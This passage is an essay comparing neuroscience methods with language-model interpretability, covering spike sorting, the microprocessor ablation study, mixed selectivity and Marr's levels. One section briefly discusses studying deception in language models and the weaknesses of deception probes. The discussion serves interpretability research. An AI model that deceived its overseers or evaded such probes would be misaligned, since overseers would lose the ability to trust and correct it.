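- Researchers can hold a second electrode right against one of the neurons while the probe records. The second electrode shows when that neuron actually spiked, so they can count how many spikes the sorter missed and how many it wrongly assigned to that neuron.

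Steinmetz and colleagues consider the third test the best, though it is difficult and so produces little data. Features have no obvious equivalent of the second electrode. An intervention can show that a direction affects the model's output, but a direction that blends two features may also affect it. Neurons are separate cells however researchers analyse them, whereas an autoencoder with more latents may split one feature into several. The number of features a layer represents may therefore depend on the method used to find them, unlike the number of neurons near an electrode.

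The mixing also happens in different places. An electrode mixes signals from neurons only in the recording, and the brain never uses the mixed signal, so separating it recovers the spikes that other neurons received. In an artificial network, the units' own values are mixed, and later layers use those mixed values. A list of separate features may describe the values usefully, but the network itself may never separate them.

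A neuron that responds to several things is a closer parallel to a unit that mixes features. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity* and, as He and colleagues note, often see it as an advantage. Nonlinear mixing gives later stages more properties to read. For example, a linear readout could detect the property mentioned earlier, "a cat in the present or a dog in the past", if one unit already responded to a suitable product of the cat and tense readings. Interpretability researchers mostly treat mixed units as an obstacle and try to separate their features, which could hide what the mixing is for.

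### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) explored whether neuroscientists would understand the brain if they could record everything in it, by trying common methods of brain research on a system that engineers already understand. The system was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's circuits under a microscope and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record every transistor without noise. The "behaviours" they studied were starting up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

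"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, then analysed the data as if it came from a brain.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
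| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences in a few transistors | The transistors shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Measure correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
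| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real connections, some missing or wrong | The accumulator affects the registers, but no such link appeared in *Pitfall* |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components followed the clock and the read/write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Some of these results are correct, but none comes close to the explanation a student of electronics would give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

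Suppose that, of the three games in the removal experiment, only *Donkey Kong* has to add two numbers whose sum carries a 1 into the last column while starting up. Removing a transistor that handles this carry would stop only that game, so it would look like a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it is part of an adder that any program could use. Recording more data from the same three games wouldn't correct this mistake, but an experiment in which the chip only added numbers might.

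Jonas and Kording give other reasons why complete data wasn't enough. The games used only a small part of what the chip can do. The method that reduced activity to six components assumed that signals add up, whereas transistors interact nonlinearly. The chip's functions are also organised in levels, which none of the methods looked for. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers who already understood binary numbers could have searched for an adder and perhaps found one, so the problem was partly not knowing what to look for.

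The same applies to copied activations. The components that followed the chip's clock resemble an accurate probe, because both detect something real without explaining what the system does with it. Some of the methods are still in use. In 2026, Chang and colleagues mapped links between neurons with the same kind of test as in the second-last row, and found many more links while mice were licking than while they weren't. The chip's results are a reason to be cautious about individual links found this way, even if the overall increase is real.

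### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own experiment. A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors, and typically have at least thousands of times as many inputs. The chip has no real spikes, so they had to define some. It was also only starting up, with no player at the controls. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

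That reply is less convincing when it comes to redundancy. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors from the chip stopped every game, but removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model hardly mattered, apparently because other neurons could perform much of the same function. Averages and weighted sums are useful when many units carry overlapping, graded signals, as they do in brains and trained networks, but much less so in a circuit where a single 0 or 1 can change everything that follows. The chip was therefore an unusually hard test for some of these methods, so their failure on it doesn't show that they would fail equally on a language model.

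There is also some evidence that these methods work better on neural networks than on the chip. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed as they had predicted. Nobody got a comparable result from the chip's six components. But the swap was an intervention that tested a specific hypothesis, which is closer to looking for an adder in the chip than to analysing whatever the recording contains.

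The chip's great advantage over a language model as a test case is that engineers know how it works, so they can tell when an analysis is wrong. A convincing but mistaken explanation of a language model may be much harder to detect.

### What is worth borrowing?

He and colleagues argue that researchers studying artificial networks should adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's framework for studying information processing. It separates three levels of explanation, which they illustrate with a cash register. At the *computational* level, the register adds numbers. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents them in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows steps such as carrying a 1. At the *implementation* level, gears or electronic circuits perform those steps.

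For deception in a language model, the computational questions include what counts as lying and when the model does it. The algorithmic questions include how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, researchers would look for the layers and units involved. According to He and colleagues, most research so far has been about implementation, and the computational level has received too little attention. The problems with deception probes support this view, because a more accurate reading of the activations won't help if researchers haven't settled what counts as deception or if their examples contain telltale words.

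The levels aren't always easy to separate. Some image-recognition networks identify objects mainly by their texture, whereas people rely more on shape. One could say that both recognise objects but use different algorithms, or that the network is performing a different task, texture recognition. He et al. accept either description. They advise studying a network's behaviour carefully first, because the network may not be doing what its developers trained it to do.

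Neuroscience also offers more specific methods, such as the *double dissociation*. Suppose removing the cat direction from a model's activations makes it worse at questions about cats. The removal may have damaged the model in general, or questions about cats may be easier to disrupt than others. The evidence is stronger if removing the cat direction harms answers about cats but not answers about tense, and removing the tense direction does the reverse, because general damage can't easily explain both results.

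Brain research also independently supports the distinction between decoding information from a system and showing that the system uses it. In the brain-wide map, activity related to the mouse's upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere, while visual information appeared in fewer areas. Meshulam and colleagues cite studies in which silencing a region that seemed involved in a decision hardly affected the animal's behaviour.

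But neuroscience's methods haven't solved the problem for brains either. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what the two fields have taken from each other, warns that silencing part of a network can lead researchers to link it to a function it doesn't have. It also cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets to silence, and 40 have about a trillion. Real networks may not be the worst case, and researchers rarely need to test every subset, but more computing power alone won't overcome exponential growth.

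Studying language models may also help neuroscience. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of that year's Cosyne conference, Olah told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The neuroscientist agrees but reports that the talk was not well received. One reason may be that many people who still work in neuroscience want to understand animals and brains in particular.

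Jonas and Kording recommend testing a method on a system that researchers already understand before trusting it on one they don't, which seems the most useful advice for both fields. Small networks trained on artificial tasks are probably better for this than the chip, because they learn their representations as larger networks do. For example, Jiang could see the weakness of removing a single probe direction in parity networks because Jiang already knew what the networks had learned to compute, whereas in a language model nobody would have known that the test was wrong.
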